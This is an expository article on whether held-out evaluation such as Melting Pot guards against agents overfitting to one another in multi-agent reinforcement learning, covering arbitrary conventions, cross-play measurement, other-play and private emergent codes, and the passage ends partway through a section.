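# Whether held-out evaluation protects against agents overfitting to one another in multi-agent training

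## The claim that any training is acceptable if the test set is held out

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build strong players of Go and StarCraft, and they also study it for settings such as road traffic, where the best action for one vehicle depends on what the others do. Agents that train together can overfit to one another, so that they perform well together but poorly with anyone else. One way to check for this is to test them with agents or people they never encountered in training and measure how much worse they perform.

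Melting Pot, a held-out evaluation from researchers at DeepMind and Google, contains more than 50 small games and over 250 test situations. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) says the project can "get away with few restrictions on training because we have a rigorous evaluation". It argues that researchers should be able to say "anything goes" about training as long as nobody trains agents on the test set, because all agents will eventually be evaluated on a common benchmark. The aim is to leave other researchers free to be inventive.

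They also say the test has to be strict because otherwise researchers may believe they are making progress while their agents become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior", leaving them brittle and unlikely to work in the real world. They cite three papers in support. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained with themselves in a cooking game did far worse when paired with a model of human play. *OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that common learning methods produced policies that coped badly with unseen opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) cautioned that strategies an agent discovers in training may fail against people.

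### Learning in company

In Running With Scissors, one of the games that Vezhnevets and colleagues built, two players move around a 13-by-21 grid, and each sees only a 4-by-4 patch around itself. The grid contains 36 tiles of rock, paper or scissors, which players collect by stepping on them. The game ends when one player tags the other, or after 500 steps. If it ends with a tag, the players score by the rules of rock-paper-scissors, weighted by what each has collected, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

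That payment is the reward. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and learning adjusts that rule to increase the total reward. A sensible policy here starts by scouting. Gaps on the grid show what the opponent has already picked up, so the player can collect whatever beats it.

In self-play, a learner trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against other agents learning alongside it. This requires no human players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out another advantage in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, which is that the opponents have about the same skill as the learner and improve as it improves. But the learner meets only the kinds of behaviour that its own training happens to produce.

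Melting Pot takes its remedy from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the animal attached. The program's performance on those examples is poor evidence of what it has learned. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, point out that a linear model always fits its training data at least as well as a constant guess does, even if the data are pure noise. The measure that matters is the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on a random future example. The standard way to estimate it is to average the loss over a test set that the program has never seen.

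Practitioners usually keep a separate portion of the data, the validation or development set, for choosing between versions of a program. *Dataset splitting*, a handbook from the University of Cambridge, shows why with an example of 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for the test. A rival method gets 68% of the test items right and yours gets 64%. The gap is only four items, so somebody who keeps changing settings and rerunning the test may well close it by luck. The handbook recommends ideally using the test data only once.

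Supervised learning puts hardly any limits on training as long as the test set is held out. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sums up the whole field's practice in nearly the same words as the Melting Pot team: anything goes on the training set, and the test set ranks the models.

The rule carries over less easily to games. A photograph stays the same whichever classifier is tested on it, but a co-player (any other agent in the same game, teammate or rival) is part of the learner's environment and may itself be learning. The 2021 announcement *Melting Pot*, by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, distinguishes physical variation, such as a change in the weather, from social variation, a change in how other individuals behave. An autonomous car, for example, has to cope with both.

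Let R(π, σ) be the expected total reward of an agent that follows policy π while its co-players follow σ. In self-play, training pushes π towards whatever earns the most reward against the current σ, and σ keeps changing because the co-players are learning too. A tester draws σ from their own population of co-players and reports the average of R(π, σ). After deployment, σ comes from whichever co-players the agent encounters. Nothing guarantees that these three sources of co-players resemble each other, and the co-players in deployment may change in response to π.

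Testers can restore part of the analogy by freezing the co-players. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that once the other players' policies are fixed, finding the best reply to them becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A set of frozen agents can then serve as a test set, which Leibo and colleagues compare to the test images of the ImageNet challenge. But a frozen population cannot include co-players that learn from the agent being tested and change in response.

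### What counts as partner overfitting

An agent suffers from partner overfitting if it does better with the agents it trained with than with unfamiliar co-players who are equally able at the task. Equal ability matters because, in a cooperative game, almost any agent scores lower with a weaker partner, whether or not it depended on the old one. Carroll and colleagues controlled for this by training another agent with the same human model they used as the test partner. That agent did much better with the model than the self-play agents did, so the partner's weakness could not explain all of the self-play agents' drop in score. In a competitive game, a weak unfamiliar opponent raises the agent's score and can hide overfitting that a strong one would expose.

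"Equally able" is hard to establish because, as Lanctot and colleagues observe, nobody can assess a strategy's quality independently of the other players' strategies. A tester therefore needs a proxy for ability, such as how well the strangers score among themselves, and each proxy relies on its own assumptions.

Incompetence differs from overfitting because an incompetent agent does badly with everyone, including its training partners. In the cooking games of the first Melting Pot release, for example, no agent beat random play even with the agents it had trained with, so low scores with strangers there are not evidence of overfitting. In Running With Scissors, by contrast, a competent agent can overfit. Suppose two agents train together and one settles on rock. The other learns to gather paper efficiently, stops looking at what its opponent does, and wins nearly every time. It then loses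 to a player who collects scissors, although it gathers paper as well as ever.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a paper on teams whose members have different roles, calls a strategy an "arbitrary handshake" if it relies on one specific response from another agent. Such a strategy works well between two agents that have both learned it.

But a policy can behave differently with different partners without being overfitted, because it takes the history of the game as input. The same unchanged policy can collect paper against one opponent and rock against another. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed an agent to do this. Its upper level estimates what the opponent is doing, and its lower level carries out a behaviour learned as a reply to that sort of opponent. To test the agent against unfamiliar opponents, they trained a separate set of 14 agents, 12 of which received a bonus for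 collecting one particular resource and a penalty for collecting the others. The two-level agent did far better against these held-out opponents than conventional agents did.

These tests are zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training with the new co-players. It may adapt to what it sees during the game, which is often the skill the tester hopes to find. But an agent that adapts can still overfit, because it learns to interpret other players' behavior from the players it trained with. It may misinterpret a new player who makes the same moves for a different reason.

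### What "protects" and "safe" can mean

The claim that held-out evaluation protects against partner overfitting can mean that it detects the overfitting, prevents it, or makes its consequences harmless. Agapiou and colleagues argue that it detects overfitting. They want researchers to stop fooling themselves, and a game with strangers can reveal a weakness that no amount of self-play would. But a low score with strangers isn't enough to diagnose overfitting, because the agents might also be incompetent or the test might be too hard for anybody. Distinguishing these explanations requires at least the agents' score among themselves and some idea of what a good player could have earned.

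A test run after training doesn't change the policy, so it can prevent overfitting only through the people who act on the result. Suppose a developer sees a poor score, changes the training method and tries again. The next agent may really be better with unfamiliar partners. But a held-out test set must influence neither the training of an agent nor the choice between agents, and these scenarios have now influenced that choice, which makes them a validation set. The more a team uses its test to reduce overfitting, the less reliably the test measures performance with unfamiliar partners outside it, unless the team has reserved a fresh set.

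The Melting Pot team also may not want to prevent agents from growing used to each other. Agapiou and colleagues especially like the idea that training could let a group of agents form its own civil society, with conventions and norms. Their method lets the group develop conventions that a newcomer wouldn't know, then tests whether its members can manage when outsiders arrive.

A held-out test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, by keeping a failing agent out of use or restricting whom it deals with. The score must also reflect the harm. Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, not their co-players, so an agent that does well at its co-players' expense can still rank first. Agapiou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that practical applications also measure whether the tested agents lower their co-players' rewards.

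Calling unrestricted training "safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the final score is trustworthy however the agents learned their policies. There is a good argument for this. Leibo and colleagues let developers show agents their co-players' observations and rewards during training, though the test withholds them. A policy that comes to rely on this information will generalise poorly and score lower on the test. Banning its use in training would add little, and would also rule out helpful uses, such as in the two-level agent of Vezhnevets and colleagues, which used its opponents' hidden information to learn but never to choose an action in play.

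But "safe" can also mean that the training itself does no harm, which a test at the end cannot ensure. Agents that ruin a berry patch over a million simulated games do little harm, but an agent that learns by setting prices for real customers could cost them money long before anyone tests it. The argument for "anything goes" concerns the credibility of results from simulated games, and it doesn't justify experimenting on people who happen to be in the environment.

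### The premises

The narrower claim to examine is that an agent's score with agents it did not train with can be trusted and reveals overfitting, however it was trained. This depends on conditions that have to be checked in each case.

Agapiou and colleagues rule out only direct training on the test scenarios, but information from the test can also reach agents in less obvious ways. In their own experiments, they did not use the generalisation score to tune the settings of their learning algorithms, but they did partly use the score of exploiters, which are agents trained directly inside a single test scenario. It is debatable whether this counts as contact with the test set, since the agents under test never trained with the scenarios' co-players, but their settings were chosen partly from results in those scenarios. Supervised learning has not been strict about test sets either. In an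 article on his book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that statistical theory prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet.

Testing every method on the same benchmark lets researchers compare them, and Hardt finds that benchmarks have their strongest record in such comparisons. In image recognition, the ranking of models on one dataset largely held on others, while the accuracy figures did not. If games behave the same way, a held-out population might reliably show which of two training methods copes better with unfamiliar agents, but still give a wrong idea of how well either would cope with the agents it later meets. The ranking is enough for choosing a method, but deciding whether to release an agent requires an accurate estimate of how well it will cope. Even the ranking may be fragile if it averages over many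 different tasks, because, as Hardt notes of recent language-model benchmarks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

Held-out evaluation also depends on whether the tester's co-players represent the ones that the agents will meet. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars who doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Their share may even change from day to day if a competitor recalls its product. The unfamiliar drivers may well be human. The co-players that the tester supplies, which Melting Pot calls a background population, have to stand in for all of these drivers. The same paper states that agents that learn only from each other can do well in the test only if self-play has explored behaviour similar to that of the background population. A good score is therefore evidence about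 the kinds of behaviour that self-play explored and the tester also included. The test doesn't show how far that result extends to a driver unlike any that self-play or the tester produced, or to one who changes habits after a week among the new cars.

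## How agents trained together come to depend on one another

In self-play, an agent adjusts its policy π to increase R(π, σ), its expected reward while its co-players follow σ. Written out in full, this is:

R(π, σ) = Σ P(h | π, σ) · r(h)

The sum is over every course h the game could take, P(h | π, σ) is the probability of that course when these particular agents play, and r(h) is the reward the agent collects from it. If all the agents share one reward, researchers usually write this as a single search for the set of policies with the highest team score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that the policies adapt to one another during that search.

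This formula doesn't determine what an agent will do in situations that its co-players never bring about. Those situations have a probability of zero, so they add nothing to the sum. Suppose a simulated car trains among cars that always give way at a junction. Its reward doesn't depend on whether it would brake for a car that doesn't give way. If it ever meets such a car, its neural network will still produce some action, but one that was never tested in training. Learning agents do try random actions, which creates some unusual situations, though usually fewer as training goes on.

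The formula also gives no reason to prefer one set of policies over another that scores equally well. For example, cars can all drive on the left or all drive on the right. Swapping left and right is what *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls a symmetry, a relabelling of the game that leaves its rewards unchanged. If two drivers have a perfect pair of policies, swapping left and right for both of them gives another perfect pair, but swapping for only one of them causes a crash.

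Adding more training partners changes σ but not the form of the problem. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* describes training with a rotating pool of teammates to maximize the average reward over that pool. An agent trained this way learns about any situation that some member of the pool brings about, but its reward still doesn't depend on what it would do in situations that no member brings about.

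### Arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Suppose both players start by choosing levers at random. A 1-point lever then earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so learning moves both players away from the 0.9 lever. Among the other nine, the best choice is whichever lever the partner pulls slightly more often. As one player pulls that lever more, it becomes a better choice for the other too. Before long both players always pull, say, lever 4, and collect 1 point every time.

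A second pair, trained separately, is just as likely to settle on any of the nine. If a player from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they have a 1 in 9 chance of pulling the same lever, so their expected score is about 0.11 points. Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. The self-play agents earned 1 point in training but completely failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

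The 0.9 lever is the only one a player can single out from the rules alone, because the other nine are interchangeable. Two strangers who both work this out will both pull it and earn 0.9. But pulling it is only safe with partners who reason the same way, and it earns nothing with a self-play agent that always pulls lever 4. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, strangers would have no basis for choosing the same one and could expect only 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that strangers then need a signal they can pick up from each other during play, because a convention tied to one training run doesn't help them.

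The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players work together to build five coloured stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. The five colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

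The 12 agents also differed in the design of their neural networks, which may explain part of this drop. The same team chose a published self-play agent because it did well with others, and found that it still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So self-play can lead to incompatible conventions in Hanabi, but how much these lower scores varies a lot with the details of training.

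### Strategies that beat only one opponent

Rivals can depend on each other too. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose an agent trains against an opponent who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It later meets a stranger who plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Its average score per round would be:

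| The agent's policy | Against the training opponent | Against the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| A third of each | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the training opponent. Paper wins half the time, against rock, and loses a quarter of the time, against scissors, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Sometimes playing rock or scissors would lower that average, so training pushes the agent towards playing only paper. Being this predictable does not hurt the agent as long as the opponent stays the same.

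But in self-play the opponent is also learning. Once the agent always plays paper, the opponent does best by switching to scissors. The agent then switches to rock, the opponent to paper, the agent to scissors, and so on. Lanctot and colleagues describe a training method called iterated best response, in which each new policy responds only to the other side's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this method repeats the same cycle forever. The game's only equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to play each move a third of the time. Best responses don't keep the players there, because every policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays that way.

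When training stops, the agent keeps its current policy. Even if it has gone round the cycle a hundred times, that policy may be suited only to its last opponent. If the policy is to always play paper, the agent loses every round to a new opponent who always plays scissors and wins every round against one who always plays rock. Any policy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so that opponent is useless for testing.

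Specialising against an opponent can still be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves equally can't lose on average, but gains nothing from an opponent who plays too much rock. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. A method designed to approach an equilibrium eventually produced policies that were harder to exploit, while their own method won more against a fixed set of opponents.

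### Cooperation without conditions

The prisoner's dilemma shows how agents can come to depend on their co-players' cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose one agent always cooperates in a ten-round game, while another cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Among cooperators, both agents behave identically and score 30. Against a player who always defects, the unconditional cooperator scores 0, while the copying agent scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Training among cooperators favors neither policy, because the situations in which they differ never arise.

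Designers can make this worse by trying to encourage cooperation, for example by rewarding each agent with the group's total score. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the other player defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Cooperating therefore always earns more, so an agent would learn to keep doing it even if it met defectors in training. Leibo and colleagues think their reward-sharing agents were exploited by defectors because they had learned only to cooperate in self-play.

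The unconditional cooperator's fall from 30 points to 0 overstates its dependence. No policy can score more than 10 against a player who always defects, so 20 of the 30 lost points are due to that player and only 10 to the agent. The loss is also bad only from the agent's point of view. If two sellers have learned never to undercut each other, customers may be glad that they are bad at doing the same with a third.

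### Dividing the work, or leaving it to someone else

Suppose two agents in a kitchen learn to split the work, so that one always cooks and the other always serves. As each gets better at its own job, the other has less reason to practise it. Suppose a second team has learned the same split, and an evaluator pairs a random member of one team with a random member of the other. Half of the possible pairs have a cook and a server, and these may work perfectly well. The other half have two cooks or two servers, and they deliver nothing. The average score falls by about half, although no single pair scores near the average.

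Leibo and colleagues saw signs of this dependence in Metabolic Cycles, a game in which players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of chemical reactions going. One group of agents did well together and in most tests with unfamiliar agents, but poorly when every player was a copy of the same agent. They concluded that some of the agents had learned specialised policies that relied on others behaving in a particular way.

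Melting Pot deliberately penalises a fixed division of labour. It draws each agent under test from the group at random and independently of the others, so a team can't count on having one of each specialist. Leibo and colleagues don't object to agents dividing up work, but they want agents to take on roles during the game in response to what the others are doing.

Some games assign each agent a role. In the game used by *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, drones chase targets and observers help the drones see them. An agent that replaces a drone takes on the same role, so specialising in one role does not hurt the team when a teammate is replaced. Agents that had each learned independently averaged 125 points with their own team and 129 when an agent trained by a different method replaced one teammate. The paper suggests that they avoided overfitting because their partners kept changing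 as they learned.

This is weak evidence that training together doesn't always create dependence, because the standard deviations were above 140 points and the new teammates all came from one training method. Changing partners also isn't always enough to prevent dependence. In the lever game, each player's partner changes throughout training too, and both players still end up on the same lever.

An agent can also leave the whole task to its partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both players receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4 points. An agent does better by resting if its partner works (1 point rather than 0.6) and by working if its partner rests (0.6 rather than 0). Once one player works and the other rests, neither gains by changing. But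 if the resting players from two different teams are paired, they get nothing. The paper also reports that standard training always ended in free-riding in a small cooking game.

An agent can learn to free-ride even when it isn't penalized for working. If a team shares its reward, an agent that stands still gets as much credit for each success as the partner that did the work. Leibo and colleagues mention such "lazy agents" as a known difficulty with sharing rewards. An agent that learned only to cook can still cook when paired with another cook, but an agent that stood still throughout training may never have learned any part of the task.

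### Private signals

When agents can send messages, they can develop a code that nobody else understands. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) tested this with a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher sees one of three numbers and sends one of five symbols, and the student has to name the number. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training.

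The researchers trained six agents, each of which played both roles with itself, and all six learned to play perfectly. They then tested 30 pairings of agents from different training runs. The student named the right number only 39% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to give three numbers different symbols, so two agents with randomly chosen codes would have the same code only one time in 60. Results varied between pairs, with a spread of 32 percentage points, as one would expect from fixed codes that partly overlap in some pairs and mislead the student in others.

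The agents could have learned to understand strangers. Every game began with a short lesson, in which teacher and student looked at the same numbers one by one and the teacher sent a symbol for each. A student that used the lesson could have understood any teacher with a consistent code. But in self-play the code was the same in every game, so the student could learn it once and ignore the lesson. When Cope and Schoots reshuffled the symbols at random for each training game, strangers understood each other 96% of the time. The original agents therefore failed because they had overfit to their partners, not because the task was too hard for strangers.

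Agents trained together can develop a private code even when they communicate with pictures instead of meaningless symbols. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) trained agents to draw an image so that a receiver could pick a matching one out of ten, where guessing would give 10%. Agents that had practised only with themselves reached 95% on handwritten digits, but only 23% with strangers. On small colour photographs they reached 60%, and 16% with strangers. The scores with strangers were above chance, so the drawings carried some meaning that outsiders could use, but most of what they conveyed was still private. Agents trained in larger groups drew pictures that looked more like the originals and that strangers understood better.

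An agent that has learned to communicate with its partner can still communicate poorly with an exact copy of itself. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents learned to send each other messages, which raised their score by 0.288. When each agent played with a copy of itself, messages raised the score by only about 0.04, and in some runs they slightly lowered it. The code an agent uses to send messages can differ from the one its partner uses to reply, and training had never required either agent to understand its own messages.

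### Why the training curve looks fine

Developers usually follow training by plotting the average reward over time. This curve shows how well agents do with their current co-players, which is what training improves. The pair that always pulls lever 4 earns the maximum, and so do the student and teacher with their private code. Free-riding can even raise the curve. In the example from Qu and colleagues, a team earns 1.2 points in total when both players work, but 1.6 when one works and the other free-rides.

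*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) presents the missing information in a table whose rows and columns both list the agents from each training run. The diagonal cells hold the scores of agents paired with their own training partners, which are the only scores a training curve shows. The other cells hold the scores of pairs that never trained together.

Repeating the training doesn't reveal this dependence, because each new run only adds another score for agents playing with their own partners. The 12 Hanabi agents reached similar scores with their own partners, averaging 23.97 points, give or take 0.04, but they used conventions that didn't work together. Someone who saw only these scores might reasonably conclude that the method gives reproducible results.

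In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' average score is always zero, whether they are improving or cycling through the same strategies. Plotting each player's score separately can hint at cycling, since the scores may swing back and forth as each player in turn finds a winning reply. Developers can also spot free-riding more easily if they record how much each agent does, not only the team's reward.

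Testing agents on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem either. Kim stopped training when agents in the same group reached 95% on digit images set aside for validation. These agents could communicate about new images, as a supervised-learning test would require, but those that had practised only with themselves still did badly with new partners.

### When dependence does little harm

In some games, agents trained together depend little on one another. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples on the same map, where they had almost no need to coordinate. The agents averaged 147.3 points with the partners they had trained with and 146.9 with partners from other training runs.

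If a team's members will never change, the agents can benefit from depending on one another. Agents that always pull lever 4 earn 1 point, more than the 0.9 from the cautious choice. Leibo and colleagues accept that a fixed division of labour can be efficient, and Cope and Schoots say that storing a code in the agents' networks may be acceptable, depending on how people will use the agents.

In the lever game, a private convention helps only if players rarely meet anyone but their own partner. Suppose each pair has settled at random on one of the nine 1-point levers, and a player meets its own partner in a fraction q of its games and players from other pairs in the rest. The player then scores q + (1 − q)/9 on average, whereas it would always score 0.9 if everybody pulled the 0.9 lever. The private convention is better only if q is above about 0.89, so players who meet a stranger in even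 one game out of eight would score more if everybody pulled the 0.9 lever.

Avoiding private conventions may also lower scores very little. Hu and colleagues trained another 12 Hanabi agents with other-play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between colours. These agents averaged 23.93 points with their own partners, 0.04 less than the self-play agents.

A developer can also give an agent an unfamiliar partner without intending to. If a developer retrains only the student in Cope and Schoots's game from a new random seed, the new student may be unable to interpret the teacher's code. Replacing a broken agent with a copy of its working partner may fail for the same reason.

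## Measuring the dependence by re-pairing agents, and training to reduce it

A developer can measure how much agents depend on their training partners by repeating the same training from several random seeds and then swapping partners between the runs. Researchers call this cross-play. Cross-play uses only the developer's own agents, so the developer can repeat it after every change to the training method without using the co-players reserved for the final test.

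Cross-play also fits the definition of partner overfitting well, since the definition compares training partners with equally able strangers. Two runs of the same method usually produce agents that score about the same with their own partners, so if they do much worse after swapping partners, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

### Filling in the matrix

In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, which they call joint policy correlation. In a symmetric two-player game without negative rewards, it has four steps:

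1. Train D pairs of agents, changing nothing but the random seed.
2. Let player 1 from each run play with player 2 from each run, without any further learning (100 games per pair in their experiments).
3. Enter each pair's average total reward in a table with D rows and D columns. The diagonal then holds the pairs that trained together.
4. Compare the mean of the diagonal, D̄, with the mean of all the other cells, Ō.

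The average proportional loss is then:

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

For example, suppose three runs give these scores:

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| Player 1 from run B | 9 | 29 | 8 |
| Player 1 from run C | 25 | 11 | 30 |

The diagonal averages 30 and the other six cells average 15, so the loss is (30 − 15) / 30 = 50%. But no pair in the table loses close to half. Agents from runs A and C do almost as well together as with their own partners, while every mixed pair that includes an agent from run B loses about two thirds. A developer who trained only A and C would have measured a 15% loss, and one who trained only A and B would have measured 68%.

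The number of runs therefore matters. If training is equally likely to settle on either of two incompatible conventions, three runs will all settle on the same one a quarter of the time, and eight runs will do so less than 1% of the time. A convention that appears in one run in ten would still be absent from all eight runs 43% of the time.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* reports that cross-play scores do tend to cluster like this in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. It also warns against treating the cells off the diagonal as independent observations. Eight runs give 56 such cells, but each agent appears in many of them, so counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is. The paper instead uses each run in only one re-pairing when it estimates the margin of error.

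A low loss from changing partners isn't a good result by itself, since agents that stand still with everybody also lose nothing. For this reason, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* first discarded the 11 of its 22 training program versions whose agents scored below 5 with their own partners.

The simple formula also fails in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the total is always zero. Lanctot and colleagues give a general version that keeps a separate table for each player. With four players and five runs, each table has 5⁴ = 625 cells, and only five of them are for groups that trained together, so they suggest sampling some of the others. They also suggest reporting the loss separately for each player, because changing partners may lower one player's score much more than another's.

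### Losses in laser tag

Lanctot and colleagues tried this measure on a game of laser tag. Two players move around a small map and fire light beams, and a player who hits the other twice earns 1 point and sends the other back to a starting place. They also tested a game of collecting apples and a game called pathfind, in which both players earn a point when both have reached their own destinations. They compared agents that had learned independently with agents from a population method of their own:

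| Game and map | Independent: own partner | Independent: other runs | Loss | Population method: own partner | Population method: other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
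| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The losses are as reported in the paper. For small3, they don't match the paper's average scores, which would give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%, but the pattern is the same either way.

The loss was larger on bigger maps, where the players see less of each other. A player who can't see its opponent has to guess where it is, and a guess based on one opponent's habits may be wrong for another. However, the measure doesn't show which player is worse off. Each cell adds up both players' points, and a player loses no points for being hit, so a low total may partly mean that players who didn't train together are better at avoiding each other.

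Like the apple game, Pathfind had almost no loss, presumably because its players don't need to coordinate either. They share their reward, but each can earn it by walking to its own destination, whatever route the other takes. A shared reward therefore isn't enough to make agents depend on each other.

The population method trains agents in levels. Agents at level 0 act at random. At each higher level, an agent trains against a mixture of the policies that the other player has learned so far, and each policy in the mixture gets a guaranteed minimum share of the games. An agent can no longer specialise against its opponent's latest policy, because it keeps playing against the older ones too. On small4, three levels cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five levels cut it to 15.6%, and ten levels cut it to 15.0%, so the last five levels added little.

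On small4, the new agents earned slightly less with their own partners but almost three times as much with partners from other runs. In pathfind, where there was hardly any dependence to remove, the same method lowered the score with the agents' own partners by 17%. A developer who measures the loss first can avoid using the method in a game that doesn't need it.

### Hanabi and other-play

Research on cross-play then turned to Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) named play with unfamiliar teammates as one of the game's main challenges for AI research, arguing that a high self-play score is of little use if teammates must follow exactly the same policy. Its experiments suggested that the learning algorithm matters. According to the summary in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023), agents trained with the ACHA algorithm failed with ACHA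 agents from other runs, while agents trained with Rainbow got decent scores.

By the formula above, the 12 self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained in 2020 lost 89% of their score when they played with one another. The remedy the researchers proposed, other-play, uses the same partners but changes how they see the game, so that arbitrary conventions stop working.

One such convention, which *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives as an example, is to hint "blue" when you want your partner to play the first card from the left. Other-play removes it as follows:

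1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which in Hanabi are the 120 ways of relabelling the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling. A card that one agent sees as blue may look red to the other.
3. The agents play a normal game, with a program translating what each agent sees and does.
4. An agent hints "blue" to get the first card played. Its partner sees a blue hint only one time in five, so the message usually fails.
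5. Learning moves away from the convention because it no longer earns much. A convention such as "play the card I point to, whatever its colour" works under every relabelling, so it can survive.

Ordinary self-play maximizes the expected reward J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of policies. Other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the designer's list. In the lever game, always pulling lever 4 is worth only 0.11 under this objective, while always pulling the unique lever is still worth the full 0.9.

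Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too. But the proof assumes that both designers know the same symmetries and that the game provides no other labels to coordinate on. It also covers only partners built for the same purpose, so it gives no guarantee for play with an ordinary self-play agent or a person.

Other-play doesn't remove conventions that don't depend on a listed symmetry. Two Hanabi players could agree that a hint about a 3 means "discard your oldest card", and rearranging the colours wouldn't affect this. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that other-play agents in three-player Hanabi averaged 23.98 points with their own partners but 17.36 when all three players came from different runs, a loss of 28%. They averaged 12.18 with Clone Bot, which the paper uses as an indication of how agents might cooperate with people.

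These figures are several years old, and later methods do better. *Off-Belief Learning* introduced a method that starts with an agent that uses no conventions and builds further levels on top of it. At every level, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners was much smaller than with other-play, and the method also did better with Clone Bot. Qu and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, published by Forkel and Foerster in 2025, of making agents act more randomly during ordinary training. This improved cross-play in Hanabi, but it didn't make agents reliable with new partners when Qu and colleagues tried it in a cooking game and a chasing game.

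Swapping agents between random seeds could still underestimate the problem, because two companies that both decide to use other-play would write different programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* simulated this by varying details such as the type of network, its size and how the learning rate changed over time, then training eight agents with each version of the program. The 11 versions that passed the competence check averaged 4.89 points in Yokai when agents from the same version played together and 4.85 when agents from different versions did.

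The result is encouraging for developers who can vary only the seed. But it covers one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions, so they may differ less than programs from separate companies would.

### Training with a wider range of partners

Other-play only works for symmetries that a designer can list. A more general approach is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that a new partner will resemble one of them. This requires a way to tell whether the training partners really are different.

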